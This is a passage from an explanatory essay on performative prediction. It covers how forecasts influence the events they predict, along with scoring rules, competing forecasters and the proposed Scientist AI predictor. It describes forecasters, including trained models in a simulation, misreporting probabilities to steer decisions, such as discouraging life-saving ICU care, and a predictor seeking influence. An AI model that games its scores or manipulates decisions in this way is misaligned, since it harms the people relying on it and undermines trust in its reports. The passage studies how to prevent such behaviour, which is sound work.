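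Armstrong suggests estimating how much a forecast might influence the outcome by asking the oracle for two forecasts, one assuming that nobody will read it and one without that assumption. For the wheat harvest, these would be 80% and 50%. A cautious editor might publish only when the gap is small. The gap is a less reliable guide when several public forecasts would be accurate. For a bank with a 10% chance of a run if the paper prints nothing, the gap could be zero or 80 points, depending on which accurate forecast the oracle finds.

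The oracle must also optimize its score on each forecast separately. If it optimized its total score, it could use the forecasts people read to make those people more predictable, and then score better on later hidden forecasts.

Hiding forecasts can also fail when several organisations run such oracles without coordinating. Suppose three newspapers each hide a random tenth of their forecasts and learn only from those. Depositors respond as in the earlier bank example if at least one paper prints a forecast, and the chance of a run is 10% if none does. When the *Courier* hides its forecast, at least one of the other papers prints its own 99% of the time. If all three forecast about 88%, runs follow in about 88% of the cases that each paper learns from, so none has reason to change its forecast. Each paper is learning from outcomes influenced by the others' published forecasts. If they all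 hid their forecasts on the same occasions, they would learn the true figure of 10%.

Hiding forecasts also has drawbacks. The hidden forecasts must be chosen at random, so they will sometimes include a warning that people needed. The oracle would also learn very slowly about rare events. If it forecast American presidential elections and hid one forecast in ten, it would get a score about once every forty years.

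### Forecasts for each possible decision

Instead of asking whether there will be many Covid-19 cases, officials could ask how likely that is with social distancing and how likely it is without. In the earlier stylised epidemic, no single forecast was accurate, because officials imposed distancing only if the forecast was high. The two conditional forecasts, 0% with distancing and 100% without, are right whatever officials decide. Boeken and colleagues give the example of climate scientists who forecast global temperatures for several levels of air pollution.

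They also prove that, if we know only which things can affect which, an accurate conditional forecast is certain to exist only if the forecast tells us nothing more about the outcome once we know the decision. This condition can fail in two ways. People might read the forecast and stay at home whatever the officials decide, so the forecast affects cases directly. Or the officials might have private information, such as a call from a hospital whose wards are filling up. If they impose distancing despite a mild forecast, they have probably had bad news, so the chance of many cases given distancing depends on what the forecast was.

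Making a forecast conditional stops it from undermining its own accuracy but doesn't remove its influence, since officials ask for conditional forecasts in order to act on them. Conditional forecasts are also less useful when a crowd makes the decision. For Diamond's bank, a correct conditional forecast is that patient depositors will get $1.81 each if 25 people withdraw early and nothing if 79 do, but each depositor wants to know how many will withdraw.

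### The impossibility result for a single forecaster

A forecaster can also misuse conditional forecasts. In the earlier example, the forecaster could expect a better score by understating the prospects of the better of two advertising campaigns, because that campaign's outcome was harder to predict. Othman and Sandholm proved in 2010 that if a decision-maker always takes the action with the best forecast, no symmetric scoring rule (one that treats all outcomes alike) can guarantee that a single forecaster will lead the decision-maker to the best action.

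Hudson illustrates this with an intensive care unit that gives extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without the extra care and 20% with it. A forecaster who gives a single number scores best by reporting exactly 70%, the highest number that doesn't trigger the care, and 90% of these patients then die. Conditional forecasts don't help. If the forecaster honestly reports 90% without care and 20% with it, the unit provides the care and the expected quadratic penalty is 0.16. If the forecaster instead reports 95% with care, the care looks harmful, so the unit withholds it and the expected penalty falls to 0.09.

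The decision-maker can remove the incentive to lie by acting partly at random. Chen, Kash and colleagues show that a forecaster has a strict incentive to be honest about every action only if every action has some chance of being chosen. The decision-maker then divides each score by the probability of the action taken, so that all the forecasts count equally on average. If the unit gave care 99% of the time when it looked better, an honest forecaster's expected penalty would be 0.16 + 0.09 = 0.25, and the liar's would be about 0.81. But the unit would have to deny care to 1% of patients who need it, and scores from those cases would be multiplied by 100, which makes them very noisy.

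Another way is to reward the forecaster for good outcomes. Boeken and colleagues prove that a small bonus for accuracy can be added without removing the forecaster's incentive to recommend the best action. In the intensive care unit, the forecaster might earn one point for each survivor plus up to half a point for accuracy. Care raises the chance of survival by 70 percentage points, so steering the unit away from it would lose the forecaster 0.7 points per patient on average, more than accuracy could add. As with Manso's fee for rating agencies, the forecaster still has an incentive to influence the outcome, but in a way the client wants. The client must also be able to put a number on everything that matters, which is hard outside simple cases.

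Boeken and colleagues also propose grading forecasts on error alone. To do this, the client estimates the part of the usual penalty that comes from the event's uncertainty and subtracts it. If the client sees n outcomes after the same forecast p, and the event happens in a share r of them, the penalty is

(r − p)² − r(1 − r)/(n − 1).

On average this equals the squared error, even with only two outcomes. Suppose a newspaper prints a 90% forecast for two similar banks, making a run 90% likely at each. The penalty is 0.01 if both suffer a run, −0.09 if one does and 0.81 if neither does. These cases have probabilities of 81%, 18% and 1%, so the average penalty is zero. The 60% forecast also averages zero, while the 100% forecast, which had the best quadratic score, averages 0.003.

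This rule removes the reward for making events predictable. It needs at least two comparable events with the same forecast, which rules out a national election, and it doesn't test forecasts for actions that nobody takes. The honest forecaster and the liar in the intensive care unit would both have an expected penalty of zero, so the rule would remove the incentive to lie without adding one to be honest.

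### Competing forecasters

Hudson's own solution is to ask two or more forecasters and score each one relative to the others. If s is an ordinary strictly proper score for the forecast about the action taken, forecaster i receives

Sᵢ = sᵢ − (average s of the other forecasters).

The scores always add up to zero. With two forecasters and the quadratic score, the penalty for uncertainty is the same for both and cancels. If q is the true probability, forecaster 1's expected score is

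(p₂ − q)² − (p₁ − q)².

A forecaster can therefore do well only by being closer to the truth than its rival, and a more predictable outcome helps neither.

The decision-maker also needs a rule for when forecasters disagree. In Hudson's main theorem, the decision-maker considers only the most favourable forecast for each action and takes the action that looks best. Suppose one forecaster tells the intensive care unit that patients who get extra care have a 95% risk of death, and the other truthfully says 20%. The unit acts on the lower figure and provides the care, and the forecaster that said 95% scores 0.56 less than its rival before subtraction. If both say 95%, the unit withholds care and both score zero, but either could gain 0.56 by truthfully saying 20%. A forecaster also doesn't gain by making a bad action look better than it is. If one claims that patients without extra care have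 only a 10% risk, the unit withholds the care and the false forecast is scored against what happens to those patients.

Hudson proves that, in every equilibrium, the decision-maker takes its preferred action and all forecasters are honest about that action. No other kind of symmetric scoring rule can guarantee this, so Hudson concludes that such incentives for honesty are unlikely to arise by accident. The theorem assumes that every forecaster knows the true probabilities and that the decision-maker follows the decision rule even when this means ignoring half the forecasts. Averaging the forecasts works with two forecasters if the decision-maker's preferences meet a standard condition. With three or more, one honest forecaster may be unable to outweigh the others. Hudson shows that the result still holds if groups of forecasters can change their reports together, or if the decision-maker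 occasionally leaves a random forecaster out of the average.

Forecasters still have only a weak incentive to be honest about actions that nobody takes. The decision-maker can strengthen this incentive by choosing at random among several actions and, unlike in the single-forecaster case, can leave out unacceptable ones. The actions also need to be specific. If a diner asks only which restaurant to visit, a forecaster might lead them to order something cheap by predicting that they won't enjoy the meal. A list of every dish at every restaurant would be very long, but Hudson shows that the diner can find the best option by repeatedly comparing two halves of the list.

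Hudson tested the method in a simulation with eight actions and eight outcomes. A simulated decision-maker usually chose the actions with the best forecasts, and the training program calculated how each forecast would affect that choice, so models could learn to exploit that effect. Models trained in the ordinary way became the most accurate about whichever action the decision-maker took. Their accuracy across all actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the decision-maker's results stopped improving. When one of these models was badly wrong about an action, training pushed it to discourage that action, so the model never corrected its error. With zero-sum scores, accuracy and the decision-maker's results both kept improving.

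In a second experiment, Hudson started with models that had already learned to steer. Competition against an identical copy worked about as well as a stop-gradient. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model removed the steering faster and more completely. The results are encouraging, but the environment was artificial, and Hudson leaves to future work tests on real data and a theory for forecasters with different information.

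Joint scoring removes the incentive to steer the decision, but the forecasts still influence it. If both make the same honest mistake, the decision-maker will act on it and both forecasters will score zero.

### Training on a fixed record

In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) propose keeping the effects of deployed forecasts out of training. They describe requirements for a system called Scientist AI, which they have not yet built. Its predictor starts with a prior, meaning initial probabilities for different theories of how the world works, and learns from a fixed dataset. The dataset records most text as something somebody said, so the predictor learns to explain what people say rather than imitate it. Training moves the predictor towards the probabilities that Bayes' rule gives for the prior and the data. This training is consequence-invariant,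 which means that developers may teach the predictor to predict what its forecasts would cause but may not reward it for those effects.

The predictor has to treat a published forecast as an intervention. Normally, a newspaper's 90% forecast of a bank run is evidence that the bank is weak, because newspapers print such forecasts about weak banks. With an intervention, the predictor instead assumes that someone set the printed number to 90% regardless of the bank's condition. This changes what the predictor expects to happen next, but not what it believes about the past. For each number the newspaper might print, there is then a single correct probability of a run. The predictor estimates this response function and doesn't have to decide which forecast to publish.

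A separate program, the scaffold, decides which forecast to publish. It uses the predictor's estimates to look for fixed points. If there are several, it must choose among them by explicit, auditable criteria, such as the lowest predicted harm. If there are none, it can choose the forecast with the smallest error. The scaffold also withholds any forecast that would raise the log-odds of a specified harm by more than a set amount compared with publishing nothing. (The log-odds of a probability q are the logarithm of q/(1 − q).) Suppose a bank has a 10% chance of a run if the newspaper prints no forecast. Printing 90% would raise the log-odds by 4.4, while printing 10% would leave them unchanged, so the scaffold would print 10%. It would still be seeking an influence on the bank, or the absence of one, but by rules that anyone could inspect.

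Bengio and colleagues also state the training rule formally. Swapping future events that the prior treats as equally likely must not change how training proceeds. In their example, a number moves up or down one step at a time, and any forecast between 25% and 75% makes itself true. A predictor could use such forecasts to push the number towards 10. A predictor with the required symmetry can't do this from both sides of zero, because if it pushes the number towards 10 when it is above zero, it must push it towards −10 when it is below zero. It could still push the number towards zero, because zero is its own mirror image.

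### The safety bound and its assumptions

Removing the reward doesn't settle the earlier dispute over whether a capable predictor might seek influence anyway. Bengio and colleagues address this by bounding the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor, which they define as one that would raise the risk of a specified harm by more than a chosen amount despite the scaffold's checks. Their theorem is

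probability of a dangerous predictor ≤ C × R.

R is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any group of untrained predictors with similar training error. C is the largest factor by which training raises the share of dangerous predictors within a group. If R were one in a billion and C were 1,000, the probability that training produces a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

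The result depends on whether C and R are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that R is small because serious harm would require many coordinated mistakes. In their example, a system that checks a mental-health chatbot would have to miss 100 warning signs for each of 100 users. If 1% of predictors would make any one of these mistakes, and the mistakes were independent, only one predictor in 10^20,000 would make them all. They offer this only as an illustration, and the theorem doesn't assume independence. Real mistakes could easily be correlated, because one wrong belief about how distressed people talk might cause thousands of them.

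They argue that C is small because nothing in training points towards the dangerous predictors. They also assume that nobody has selected the prior or the data to produce a particular effect, and that even a perfect predictor would be safe behind the scaffold's checks over a long series of forecasts. However, many small risks, each acceptable alone, could add up over such a series. Nobody can calculate C or R in practice. Testers could show that R is large by finding many dangerous predictors, but failing to find any would not prove that it is small.

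The argument does not cover honest errors due to limited data or computing power, or harms that a single mistaken forecast could cause. It therefore fits bank runs poorly, since one alarming article may be enough to start a run.

One objection is that the dataset won't stay fixed, since developers will want to train a new predictor next year on data that includes bank runs this year's forecasts helped to cause. Bengio and colleagues reply that such events may enter a later dataset only as ordinary observations for the next predictor to explain. This year's predictor gains nothing from them, so it has no incentive to shape next year's data.

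That addresses the incentive well but leaves the influence in place, and a series of such predictors could resemble the retraining loop. Their advantage over ordinary retraining is that, if the records include what the newspaper printed, the next predictor can account for the possibility that the forecasts caused the runs. If equally weak banks always received the same forecast, it may still be unable to tell. Bengio and colleagues suggest deliberately creating small situations in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the data, which would help. The rule also can't stop customers from dropping predictors with poor live records, which would select for influence from outside the training process.

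### Delays, rounding and open choices

Simpler measures can reduce incidental effects without any change to training. A newspaper could delay a forecast until readers can no longer affect the event. France did something similar when it moved voting in its western territories to Saturday, so that people there voted before the forecasts came out. Delaying a forecast removes its influence on the event, but also makes the forecast useless to anyone who wanted to prepare. Boeken and colleagues mention a milder version, in which epidemiologists forecast only a short time ahead, so that new public health measures don't have time to change the number of cases much.

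Coarser forecasts give a forecaster fewer ways to influence the outcome, which protected the second forecaster in Armstrong's simulation. But rounding can make exaggeration worse. The film forecaster maximises its score by publishing 76.7% when the accurate forecast is 70%. If it may publish only multiples of ten, it chooses 80%, which has an expected penalty of 0.2080, compared with 0.2100 for 70%. Broad categories can also cause sudden reactions among readers who act on labels, because a tiny change in the estimate can move a bank from "safe" to "at risk". The choice of format may matter more than how coarse the forecast is. In Westwood and colleagues' voting game, win probabilities lowered turnout, while vote shares had no detectable effect.

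Using several independent forecasters reduces the effect of random errors on the public as a whole, and ordinary competition weakens the incentive to exaggerate. As the coin example showed, neither removes the influence that all the forecasts share.

When several forecasts would each be accurate if printed, an editor can openly choose one instead of leaving the choice to a scoring rule or to whichever forecast came first. One reasonable policy is to print the accurate forecast closest to what would happen if the paper printed nothing, which a counterfactual oracle could estimate. For the bank, that forecast is 10%. The editor would also need to know how readers would respond to each number, which brings back the problem of untested conditional forecasts. A forecaster trying to cause a run could claim that printing 10% would lead to a 30% chance of one. The editor would then think the 10%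 forecast inaccurate and might print 90% instead, so the claim would never be tested. In principle, Hudson's joint scoring could discourage this lie if the printed number were treated as the decision.

The wheat economist doesn't have this choice, because only one public forecast is accurate. Publishing 50% lowers the chance of a glut by 30 points whether the economist wants a high score, wants only to be accurate, or has no stake in the harvest. The chance stays at 80% only if the growers don't see the forecast or if it's published in a form they won't act on.
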